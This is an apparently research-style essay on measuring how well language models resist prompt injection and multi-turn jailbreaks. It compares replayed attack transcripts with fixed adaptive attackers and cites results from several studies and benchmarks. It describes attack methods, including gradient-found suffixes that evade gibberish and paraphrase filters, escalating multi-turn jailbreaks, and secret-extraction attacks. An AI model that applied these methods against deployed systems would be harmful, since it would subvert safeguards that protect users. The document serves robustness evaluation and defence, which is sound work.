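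The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence, and used gradients to find a string of text to add to the malicious instruction. The attack succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence that Zhan and colleagues tested. Without the added string, the instruction had succeeded 56% of the time on the undefended Vicuna agent and only 9% of the time on the undefended Llama agent.

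Zhan and colleagues also ran a replay test on two defences, using strings they had optimized against the undefended agent. One of the defences rejects text that looks like gibberish, as strings found with gradients often do. Against this defence, the replayed strings succeeded 24% of the time on Vicuna and 22% on Llama, while strings designed to read more naturally succeeded 76% and 61% of the time.

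The other defence paraphrases the outside text before the agent reads it. Replayed strings succeeded 53% of the time on Vicuna and 8% on Llama, while strings built to survive paraphrasing succeeded 79% and 54% of the time. Both kinds of string came from gradient searches, so a general difference in effort is a less likely explanation for this gap than for the one in the single-template comparison. Replaying strings exposed the weakness of paraphrasing on Vicuna but missed most of it on Llama.

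Zhan and colleagues then tried the strings written for each defence on the other defences. In most cases the strings worked best on the defence they were written for, as the security argument predicts. But the experiment covers only small models and an attacker with full access, which few people attacking a commercial system would have.

### When the adaptive attack fails

An adaptive attack that works shows that a defence is not robust, but one that fails leaves much the same uncertainty as a failed replay. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist prompt injection, tried an automated adaptive attack on its defence, but the attack program never received a signal that would have helped it improve its attempts. The paper did not treat this as evidence of robustness, left the runs out of its results, and limited its claims to static attacks.

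An adaptive attacker also produces only a lower bound on *W*. This bound is often much higher than the one from replay, which is a good reason to prefer it, but the true maximum may be higher still. Nasr and colleagues accept that a test can't prove a defence robust, and that evaluators can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail. So the claim that an adaptive attacker "measures" robustness is a little too strong.

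An upper bound requires an argument that covers every permitted attack. For instance, some agents plan all their actions before they read any outside text, so no injected instruction can add an action to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their search experiments because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They add that these designs suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful.

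*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defended set-ups against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Those failed attacks would be weak evidence on their own, but they count for more here because an attacker who gets the model to reveal a secret must still get it past the filter. An attacker might still find a form of the secret that the filter doesn't recognize.

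Defences outside the model still need adaptive tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most of their reported security was measured on static benchmarks, as it was for earlier defences shortly before attackers broke them. Some developers have attacked their own systems, but nobody has yet tested all these defences with a common set of adaptive attacks.

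### Automation and the problem of equal effort

The claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated now looks weaker than the rest of the argument. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had AI agents try to break published defences for image classifiers. Their own agent broke 13% of the real defences, and a stronger language model broke 21%. *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI research agents had developed attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones on jailbreak and prompt-injection tests. These attacks need access to the model's internals, and the paper doesn't call any of them genuinely novel. Still, improving on existing methods is a large part of what human experts do when they attack a new defence.

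Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, some weak defence will withstand it. This applies to a program that always attacks in the same way, but less to an agent that can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. Automation would also make it easier to spend the same effort on every target, for instance by giving each one the same live attacker.

Equal effort wouldn't be enough to compare systems if they all failed completely. In the secret-keeping tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret under default safety settings. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds, and Claude took longer. The three would get the same strict worst-case score. Athalye and colleagues would mostly agree, since they argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one adds no robustness. But a company that can detect and block an attacker after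 ten rounds has good reason to care which model lasts longer.

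## The case for fixing the attacker instead of the transcript

Replay removes the differences between attackers, but also their ability to adapt. The third approach uses the same attacking model against every target, with the same instructions, goals and limit on attempts, and lets it adapt to each target's responses.

The live success rate *A*(*M*) depends on the target, the attacker and the budget, so the evaluator fixes the attacker and budget and compares *A* across targets. Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical example to explain why such conditions have to match. It would be unfair to compare three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. It is similarly unfair to compare the success rate against a model that faced 10 attempts per goal with the rate against one that faced 50.

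### Running the test

Jain and colleagues' main experiment shows how this works in practice. They call one complete run of an attacker against a target on one task a *battle*.

1. Write the tasks. Each task gives the target a role and a job, marks the text that the attacker controls, and includes a coded rule for deciding whether an attack worked. In one task, the target assesses suppliers, and the attacker wins if a particular supplier gets a security score of at least 70.
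2. Choose the attacking model, write its instructions, and freeze both, along with the program that carries messages between attacker and target.
3. Set the attempt budget, in this case 15.
4. Tell the attacker its goal and let it write a text. Insert the text into the task and send the task to the target in a fresh session.
5. Apply the rule. If the attack failed, show the attacker the target's reply and the scorer's feedback, and let it try again. Stop at the first success or when the budget runs out.
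6. Repeat the battle several times with the attacker's notes wiped, because both models vary from run to run.
7. Do the same for the other targets, changing nothing else.

Jain and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both as attackers and as targets, which gave nine pairings. They ran five battles for each pairing on each of 21 tasks, or 945 in total. The battles took an average of 6.6 minutes each and about 26,000 model calls altogether, half of them by the attackers.

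Anyone who repeats the test will get new transcripts, so the published description has to let them rebuild the attacker, which takes more than the model's name. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which every attacker and every defence used the same model, gpt-oss-20b, and only the surrounding programs differed. Success rates still varied by 23.3 percentage points between the best and worst attacking programs. The description should therefore include the attacker's code and full instructions, the exact versions and sampling settings of both models, the number of battles, what the attacker sees between attempts, and whether the target remembers earlier attempts.

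The scoring rule matters just as much. Under the main rules, Opus lost 25 of its 315 battles and GPT-5.4 lost 30. Jain and colleagues also tried a broader rule that counted protected text anywhere in the output as a loss, even in a refusal that quoted it. Under that rule, Opus lost 48 and GPT-5.4 lost 34, which reversed their order.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, calls for evaluators to set attempt budgets in advance and lock model versions. An evaluator who chooses the budget after seeing the results can pick one at which a favoured model is ahead. The survey also does not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence when the budget or the judge is unclear.

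### What 945 battles found

Each cell below gives the share of 105 battles in which the attacker succeeded at least once.

| Attacker | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |
| All three | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The choice of attacker mattered at least as much as the choice of target. The Opus attacker won 16.8% of its battles, the Gemini attacker 12.1% and the GPT-5.4 attacker 5.4%. Gemini was never more robust than another target against any attacker, but its disadvantage ranged from zero to 16 percentage points. The overall difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 as targets was small enough to be chance.

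On a single task, the result can depend on which model is the attacker. In the 60 runs with forged reviews against Gemini, 20 for each attacker, the Gemini attacker succeeded in 15, the Opus attacker in 11 and the GPT-5.4 attacker in none. None of the three attackers ever succeeded against Opus. An evaluator who used only GPT-5.4 as an attacker would have concluded that Gemini and Opus resist forged reviews equally well.

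The number of attempts mattered too. Jain and colleagues took the same battles and counted only the successes up to an earlier cut-off.

| Attempts counted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one attempt would have made all three models look almost perfect. The control experiment on the attacker's memory suggests that the later successes weren't just luck from extra attempts. With the same number of attempts, attackers won 13 of 36 battles with memory and none without it.

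Eleven of those 13 wins came from the Opus attacker, although GPT-5.4 attacked in just as many battles, so memory may help some attackers much more than others. In two of the wins, the target had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, which hardly counts as a security failure. The experiment also can't show how much of memory's benefit comes from learning from the target's replies and how much comes from not sending the same thing again.

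*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern at OpenAI. With the same number of queries, an attacker that saw the results of its earlier queries succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, especially when there were many queries.

### The price of learning from the target

Adaptive attackers need access to the target, and querying it costs money. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, measured what the queries buy. They compared three ways of producing test conversations:

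- *Prior-knowledge* methods never consult the target. They use either a fixed benchmark or messages from an attacking model that has only its instructions to go on.
- *Offline* methods train the attacking model on a large collection of ordinary user messages and the target's replies to them.
- *Online* methods let the attacking model send its own messages to the target and train it on the results.

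The attacking model was Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, and the targets were five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the first task, the attacker tried to make the target disown a correct answer. In the second, it tried to make the target ignore a preference that the user had stated earlier, such as a food allergy. The third task was to get harmful text. These are the average success rates over the five targets:

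| Method | Disowned answer | Ignored preference | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 4.4% | 25.0% | not tested |
| Instructions only | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Offline training | 10.4% | 0% | 14.5% |
| Online training, one message | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| Online training, two messages | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

Online training needed a few thousand queries to the target. The offline attacker trained on 140,000 conversations per target, but could use the same training for all three tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that offline training might become more efficient for an evaluator with more than a hundred different goals. The fixed benchmark needed no queries beyond the test itself.

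The preference task is an exception. The fixed benchmark found more failures than either online attacker on three of the five targets, all but the two largest models. So an online attacker, especially a small model, doesn't always find more failures than a good fixed benchmark.

The online attackers also tended to settle on a single trick. To make Qwen3-8B disown its answers, the one-message attacker always accused it of having just made a mistake. This worked about half the time, but an evaluator can learn little about a model's other weaknesses from a high success rate with one trick. Training separate attackers, each on a different single example, produced more varied tricks, though some rarely worked.

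The attacker was fixed in a looser sense in this experiment than in the 945 battles. Huang and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each target, using the same starting model and training method, but the resulting attackers differed. The ranking of targets depended on how many messages the attacker could write. In the harmful-text task, one-message attackers succeeded 65% of the time against Mistral 7B and 96% against Qwen3-14B. Two-message attackers succeeded 66% of the time against Mistral 7B and 30% against Qwen3-14B.

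### Which parts of the attacker matter

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds five published multi-turn jailbreak programs as sets of interchangeable parts. Each program has a judge, an overall strategy, a way of writing the next message, a way of rewriting a failed message, and a rule for when to continue, retry, start again or stop. The paper tests these parts on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench.

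They first showed how much the published comparisons depended on unequal conditions. The original set-ups allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. When every program had at most 10 exchanges and could not restart, the share of goals that ActorBreaker reached on GPT-4o fell from 64.8% to 30.8%, while the share for Crescendo, which steers a harmless conversation step by step towards the harmful request, rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. The choice of judge made an even larger difference for a program called FITD. In its original set-up, FITD reached 86.8% of goals on GPT-4o according to its own judge, but only 17.6% when three judges had to agree.

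With the small budget and all three judges, Crescendo was the best attacker on three of four targets, and XTeaming was the best on GPT-5. GPT-5 was the most robust target against all five programs, which is encouraging for ranking models with a single attacker. The order of the other targets depended more on the attacker. Crescendo reached more goals on GPT-4o than on Llama 3 8B (67.3% versus 45.9%), while FITD reached fewer (17.6% versus 22.6%).

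The researchers then replaced Crescendo's parts one at a time with parts from the other programs. Changing how the attacker writes its next message had the largest effect, substantially reducing Crescendo's success rate. The rewriting method and the rule for continuing or stopping mattered less. Crescendo and XTeaming, which had the best message writers, are the only two programs that write each message after reading the conversation so far. The other three plan their messages in advance. This fits the argument for live attackers, although the message writers differ in other ways too.

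A program that combined Crescendo's message writer with XTeaming's other parts beat both originals on 19 of 21 targets. All of its parts had already been published, which shows how quickly a standard attacker can fall behind.

### A stronger attacker and a target trained on it

Most of these attackers are general-purpose models told to attack, but OpenAI trained GPT-Red specifically to do so. It learned through *self-play*, in which an attacker and a group of targets train against one another.

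In each round, the training program picks a task, a target and a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address. It also picks a place where the attacker may write, such as an email or a web page. The attacker tries drafts on the target, reads the results and submits a final attack. If the attack breaks the rules about what the attacker may change, the attacker earns no reward. Otherwise, the program inserts the attack into the target's task. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the target earns one for resisting it and finishing the task. Both models then learn from the result. OpenAI used roughly as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models.

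Training against many targets taught the attacker to look for each one's particular weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine frozen targets, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks were often specific to the target they were written for, which is the main reason to hold the attacker fixed instead of its output.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the finished attacker beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. Its special training explains only part of the lead, because GPT-5.5, without that training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote one attack without querying the target and did much better when it could query. Human red-teamers are still needed. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised.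 You'd Never Know* reports that human contestants broke every model in the competition, and Wallace and colleagues accept that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tried.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The test used tasks that were new to the model, but the attacks came from the same attacker it had been trained against.

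GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red did not then train against GPT-5.6. During self-play, the attacker's success rate dropped each time the target learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then moved on to new ones. The 0.05% figure was measured just after the target had trained, before the attacker had trained again. It shows that the training worked against this attacker, but it can't show how the model would do against an attacker that uses different strategies.

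GPT-5.6 did less well in OpenAI's harder tests, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. For one test, OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. For others, it held back whole datasets or every coding-agent task from training. These tests used indirect injections and their grading was noisy, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 0.05%, but they suggest that success against familiar attacks only partly carries over to unfamiliar ones.

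The contest scenarios also allow a rough comparison between replayed and live attacks. None of the saved human attacks succeeded when OpenAI reran them on GPT-5.6, while GPT-Red, attacking the model live in the same scenarios, had a success rate below 4%. But GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red, so a fairer comparison between models would give GPT-Red the same amount of further training against each target, or use an attacker that no developer had used in training.

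### What one attacker can't find

A fixed attacker finds only the attacks it can devise and doesn't refuse to write. Jain and colleagues point out that their attackers' refusals limit what the test can discover, and GPT-5.4's failure on the forged reviews could have come from either inability or refusal. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported in 2024 that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

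The usual reply is to pool several attackers. Jain and colleagues found that three attackers together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful texts as the best single one, but used three times as many battles. This is weaker evidence for pooling than it seems, because running the best attacker three times would probably have produced even more. No two attackers ever wrote the same successful text, so the combined totals are exactly the sums of the separate ones.

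Counting the tasks on which each target failed is more informative. The Opus attacker alone beat Opus on 7 tasks, GPT-5.4 on 8 and Gemini on 9. The other two attackers added no tasks for Opus, one for GPT-5.4 and three for Gemini, including one in which a shopkeeper in a game gives away goods to someone posing as the game master. Some of these gains could have come from running more battles, but the shopkeeper task looks like a real blind spot for the Opus attacker. It never won that task in 15 battles, while the GPT-5.4 attacker, the weakest overall, won it 8 times.

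Pooling attacks from several models can't supply an attack that all of them refuse to write. OpenAI avoids this problem in some experiments by using an internal model without the usual training to refuse. Outside evaluators generally can't get such a model from a commercial developer, so they still need human attackers or open models that they can retrain.

### Equal budgets and unequal pressure

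Fifteen attempts may put more pressure on a target that explains its refusals than on one that refuses in a single line, because the explanations give the attacker more to work with. That difference arguably belongs in the score, since a real attacker would benefit from it too. The case for counting the attacker's familiarity with a target is weaker. The Gemini attacker won 22.9% of its battles against Gemini and 6.7% against each of the others, perhaps because a model is good at writing text that would persuade the same model.

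Leaving out the battles in which a model attacked itself would create a new problem. Opus was the strongest attacker overall, and it would be the only target that never faced that attacker. Its failure rate would fall from 7.9% to 4.8%, while GPT-5.4's would rise from 9.5% to 11.0%. Using an attacker from outside the models being tested avoids this, as long as it isn't closely related to one of them.

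Evaluators can also measure a budget in attempts, words, computing time or money, and a ranking that holds for one may fail for another. They can partly address this by reporting the full curve of the attacker's success rate against budget. Gemini had the highest failure rate at every cut-off in the 945 battles, so its last place doesn't depend on where the test stopped. Opus did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 through ten attempts and slightly better by fifteen. Those gaps may be chance, but if two curves really cross, neither model is more robust at every budget, and the better choice depends on how long an attacker can keep trying before someone notices.

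Curves also help compare attackers. When MT-JailBench ran the message writers from Crescendo and XTeaming repeatedly, Crescendo's reached a high success rate within a few runs, and XTeaming's caught up later. Testing only at a small budget would have made XTeaming's writer look much weaker than it is.

### Attackers that change or disappear

Unlike a saved transcript, an attacker that runs on a company's servers can change without notice. In the main experiment, the Opus attacker won none of its five battles against Gemini on the shopkeeper task. In a later experiment by Jain and colleagues, it won 10 of 15 against the same target with no added defence. With so many pairings and tasks, chance could produce one gap like this. The models may also have changed between the two experiments, but nobody can check because Jain and colleagues did not record which revision of each model they used.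 Outsiders can't run GPT-Red at all, because OpenAI keeps it internal to prevent misuse.

An attacker with public weights solves most of this problem. The evaluator can save the weights, the software version and the sampling settings, and anyone can run the same attacker years later. A small attacker can be useful. Huang and colleagues' attacker, with 4 billion parameters, got harmful text from a model eight times its size in 89% of cases. Replacing it with an attacker twice as large made no clear difference on the disowned-answer task. But those targets were open models without extra defences, and a small attacker might never succeed against a well-protected commercial system. Every target would then score zero, and the test could not distinguish between them.

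Publishing the attacker also lets developers train against it, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, and a very low failure rate then means as little as the 0.05% did. An evaluator can keep one attacker unchanged for comparisons over time and add newer ones that developers haven't seen to look for new weaknesses. Scores from a new attacker aren't comparable with older scores until the evaluator has also run it on the old targets, which commercial developers often withdraw after a year or two.

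## What happens when a recorded conversation meets a different model

A saved conversation can stop making sense when an evaluator replays it to a new model. Most messages after the first respond to what the original model wrote, and the new model may have written something else.

A harmless example is a recorded conversation about planning a dinner party. The user asks for a menu, and the source model suggests a soup, a curry and a lemon tart. The user's second message asks for the curry recipe, and the model gives one with peanuts. In the third message, the user says a guest is allergic to peanuts and asks what to use instead.

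An evaluator then sends the same three messages to a new target, which answers the first by asking whether any guests have allergies. A live user would have mentioned the peanut allergy. The recorded user instead asks for the curry recipe, although nobody has suggested a curry. The target offers one made with coconut, and the recorded user then asks it to replace peanuts that were never in the recipe. Because the target asked a sensible question, the conversation went wrong, and the evaluator can learn very little about how the target handles allergies.

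The longer a recorded attack is, the less likely the whole script is to fit a conversation with a different model. Suppose each attacker message after the first has an 80% chance of fitting the conversation, given that all the earlier ones did. An eight-turn attack has seven such messages, so the whole script fits with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21%. At 90% per message, it would be 48%. These per-message rates are invented, and the real ones will depend on the attack and on how similar the two models are.

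Some messages fit whatever the model replied. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that 36.4% of user turns in real multi-turn conversations were self-contained. If each of the seven messages has a 36.4% chance of being self-contained and otherwise fits 80% of the time, the chance that the whole script fits rises to about 39%. But these were ordinary users, and an attacker who tries to get slightly further with each message probably writes fewer self-contained ones.

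A script that no longer fits can still succeed, for example if its last message is a complete request that the target would have granted anyway. The 21% is therefore not a forecast of the attack success rate.

Evaluators can also write scripts that hardly drift. *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a study of what happens when one model takes over a conversation from another, uses everyday tasks split into 3 to 12 requirements. It reveals one requirement per message, word for word and in a fixed order, regardless of the replies. Messages like these suit almost any model. An attack written this way would be easy to replay, but it would leave out the attacker's reactions to the target, which are the main reason to attack over several turns.

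### Putting the old replies back

Full-history replay avoids the mismatch by including the source model's replies. In the dinner example, the question about replacing peanuts makes sense because the peanut recipe is in the history. But the history attributes that recipe to the target, which would have asked about allergies first.

Forcing a target to continue from another model's replies can make it look weaker than it is. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all of a Llama model's replies were safe at the start of one set of conversations, but only about 45% were by the eleventh message. In longer conversations, the simulated user's messages later became less harmful, yet the model's replies did not recover. The paper suggests that a model's earlier concessions stay in the context and make further ones more likely, but the earlier harmful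 requests stay there too and could also explain the result. If the paper's explanation is right, a forced history gives the attacker several concessions that the new target might never have made.

Replaying a transcript can also make a target model look more robust than it is. If the source model hedged in every reply, those replies may make a laxer target more careful than it would have been on its own. A target may also become more cautious when the history looks nothing like its own writing.

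Recent models do respond to what the history contains. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday safety questions, changed one earlier user message in each of 60 conversations and kept all the model replies fixed. In one conversation, the user wants to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and the edit changes the vehicle's height from 2.26 to 2.00 metres. GPT-6 Sol went along with the user's plan in 17% of trials when the history contained a risk and in 85% when the edit removed it. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 3% and 73%. One line near the start of a conversation can therefore determine the last reply, though this test changed only user messages.

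Inheriting another model's lines has smaller effects in ordinary tasks. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested 72 ordered pairs of models, with the second model continuing a conversation the first had begun. The switch made a statistically significant difference for 16 pairs on a reading test and 18 on an instruction-following test, compared with about four expected by chance on each. On the reading test, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 0.04 lower after taking over from GPT-5-nano, while GPT-5-nano scored about 0.04 higher after taking over from Gemini 3. Switching between versions of GPT-5 changed almost nothing. The reading test may understate the problem, because the second model could always check the passage in the conversation history, while the target of an attack transcript has nothing comparable to check.

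OpenAI has used forced histories on a much larger scale to predict how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ordinary ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. To isolate the effect of the old histories, they compared how GPT-5.4 behaved when continuing GPT-5.2's conversations and when continuing its own. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Differences between the test environment and the real product caused larger errors. In the worst case, the test predicted 1.7 incidents per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2.

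This result is fairly encouraging for forced histories, but it comes from the easiest setting. The two models were close relatives, and most users were not trying to break them. An attack collection, by contrast, contains histories kept because they worked on the source model. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that generating one reply may miss how the user and the model adapt to each other. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their early predictions, but an attacker has much more reason to adapt than someone asking for homework help.

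Evaluators can measure the effect of a forced history by comparing the target's behavior after it with the target's behavior after a history it produced itself. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) does this for agents that carry out a series of tasks, such as planning the stages of a trip. It replaces the model about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, then compares the new model's score on the remaining tasks with its score when it did the earlier ones itself. The same comparison would work for attacks, but only in conversations where the target had reached a similar point through its own replies, and a robust target may have hardly any of these.

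### Whether models notice replies they did not write

A forced history would be less of a concern if models treated it exactly like their own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* with 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games. They first found the choices on which a model gave the same answer to seven wordings of the question. In one version of the test, they then inserted an earlier reply in which the model appeared to prefer the other option, and asked for its final answer.

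A model *detects* an insertion if, when asked, it correctly identifies the inserted text as not its own. It *resists* if it returns to its usual preference, whether or not it identifies the text as foreign. In the test with an inserted earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted without detecting the insertion in 28% of cases, and detected it but went along with it in 4%. Across this and two other ways of inserting text, it detected 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference and never mistook its own text for an insertion.

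Detecting inserted reasoning and resisting it seem to rely on different clues. Rewriting the reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much better at detecting it but had little consistent effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference. An evaluator who rewrites the recorded replies to sound like the target might therefore prevent detection and still get a distorted result.

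Detection was more common when the recorded replies described serious misbehaviour. Opus 4.5 disowned them in 88% of these transcripts. But Wang and colleagues had no comparable transcripts that Opus had written itself, so they couldn't check how often it would wrongly disown its own bad behaviour. This is a concern because, on a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most successful work, both its own and other models'.

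The testing software created some of the clues by inserting hidden formatting tags when it reloaded saved GPT-5.2 messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own, and removing them substantially changed the detection rates. Anyone who replays full histories should therefore inspect the raw text that reaches the target.

Wang and colleagues also replaced replies in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on the replacement without being asked, and they did so rarely. An evaluator who searches the replies for complaints about forged text will miss most of the effect, since a model can resist without commenting.

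A model may process another model's replies differently from its own even if it doesn't comment on them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured *entropy*, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Five large chat models each had lower entropy when reading their own replies than replies from any of the other four. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey conclude that a model's behaviour after inserted text is not its natural behaviour, which complicates red teaming. They didn't measure how much this changes an attack's chance of success, and the models they tested were well behind the best available.

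### Correcting for the difference with probabilities

Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, which trains programs by rewarding good actions, have long had a similar problem, because they often want to know how a new policy would perform but only have records from an old one. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes this problem in dialogue, where the recorded histories are those the old model reached, and using them ignores how the new model would change later turns.

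The standard correction is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to the recorded conversations that the new model would have been more likely to produce. Write *x*ₜ for the attacker's message at turn *t*, *y*ₜ for the reply, and *h*ₜ for everything the model has seen before it replies, including *x*ₜ. Let *q* be the probability that the attacker writes a given message after a given conversation, and let *S* and *N* be the reply probabilities of the source model and the new target. The probability of a two-turn transcript with the source model is

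*q*(*x*₁) × *S*(*y*₁ | *h*₁) × *q*(*x*₂ | *h*₁, *y*₁) × *S*(*y*₂ | *h*₂)

With the new target, *N* takes the place of *S* and everything else stays the same. Dividing the second probability by the first cancels every *q*. For a transcript with *T* turns, this leaves the weight

*w* = [*N*(*y*₁ | *h*₁) / *S*(*y*₁ | *h*₁)] × … × [*N*(*y*_T | *h*_T) / *S*(*y*_T | *h*_T)]

If *z* is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, the average of *w* × *z* over all *n* recorded conversations estimates the success rate the same attacker would have had live against the new target. Because *n* must include failures, a collection of successful attacks is enough only if it also records how many attempts failed.

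Suppose the source model refuses an opening request half the time. The attack eventually succeeds in 80% of the conversations where the model first complies and in 10% of those where it first refuses. A more cautious target refuses the opening request 75% of the time but otherwise behaves the same. Conversations that begin with compliance get a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and those that begin with a refusal get 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 1.5 × 10% = 27.5%, which equals the target's true rate, compared with 45% for the source model.

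The cancellation is very useful for attacks by people, because nobody can write down the probability that a person will choose a particular message. It requires the attacker to react the same way to the same words from either model. That assumption fails if the attacker knows which model they are talking to and plans accordingly.

In full-history replay, the new target writes only the last reply, but the evaluator should still weight each history by the formula's ratios for the earlier replies. Ordinary full-history replay gives every history a weight of 1, as if the target were just as likely as the source model to reach it.

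The correction becomes unreliable in long conversations. If the new target is half as likely as the source model to give each recorded reply, the weight after eight turns is (1/2)⁸, or 1/256, so the transcript barely affects the estimate. Since the weights average 1 over all possible transcripts, a few others must have very large weights, and the estimate depends on whether the evaluator happened to record them.

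Suppose the source model chooses between two replies with equal probability at every turn, while the new target chooses them 25% and 75% of the time. After eight turns, 1,000 weighted transcripts provide about as much information as 168 live conversations with the new target. After thirty turns, they provide about as much as one.

The problem is much worse for real replies, because a reply's ratio is the product of the ratios for each of its words. If the new target gives every word of a 200-word reply 95% of the probability that the source model gave it, the ratio for the whole reply is less than 1 in 28,000.

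*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under some additional assumptions, the variance of the estimate grows at least exponentially with the number of steps. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) compares refinements, one of which weights each reward using only the steps up to that point. This doesn't help when the judge scores only the final reply, because that reward's weight still includes every step.

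Another refinement compares how often the two policies visit each situation, however they got there. Liu and colleagues show that in some cases this stops the variance from growing exponentially. But a model's situation in a conversation is the entire history, and two long histories are almost never identical. An evaluator could group them into a few types, such as "has refused" and "has partly complied", but the estimate would be wrong if the grouping hid something that affects the next reply.

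No weighting can recover paths that are missing from the records. If the source model always refused the first message, there are no transcripts of what an attacker does after a model agrees to it. A new target that agrees 30% of the time could be very easy to attack once it has agreed. Liu and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that every ratio is finite, which requires the old policy to have had some chance of doing anything the new one might do.

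This method is also hard to use in practice because it requires the probability of each reply under both models, and companies that host models often don't reveal these probabilities. They are even harder to calculate for models that reason privately before replying, because the probability of the visible reply depends on all the reasoning that could have led to it. The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks set, an obvious candidate for this method, no longer contains the models' replies, so nobody can calculate the weights from it. For most multi-turn attacks, running a new attacker is easier than correcting the old transcripts.

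### Changing the replies but keeping the user's messages

Changing the replies in a conversation and running the rest again shows more directly how they affect it. Li, Li and colleagues did this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), using five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B) and 627 instructions for ordinary tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving maths problems. A simulated user reveals each instruction piece by piece, and a task-specific test scores the model's last reply.

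In the first experiment, researchers took 2,973 finished conversations and replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged." They kept the recorded user messages and had the same model write a new final reply. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval for the increase was 0.013 to 0.041.

This average combines much larger effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks. DeepSeek's scores fell by 0.149, while the other four models improved. On pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. About a quarter of these 1,924 outcomes changed, although the average barely moved. An evaluator who found the same average attack success rate with original and edited histories therefore couldn't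 conclude that the history made no difference.

Shorter histories don't seem to explain the effect. In 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated the neutral word until the text was about as long as the original reply. The average gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word.

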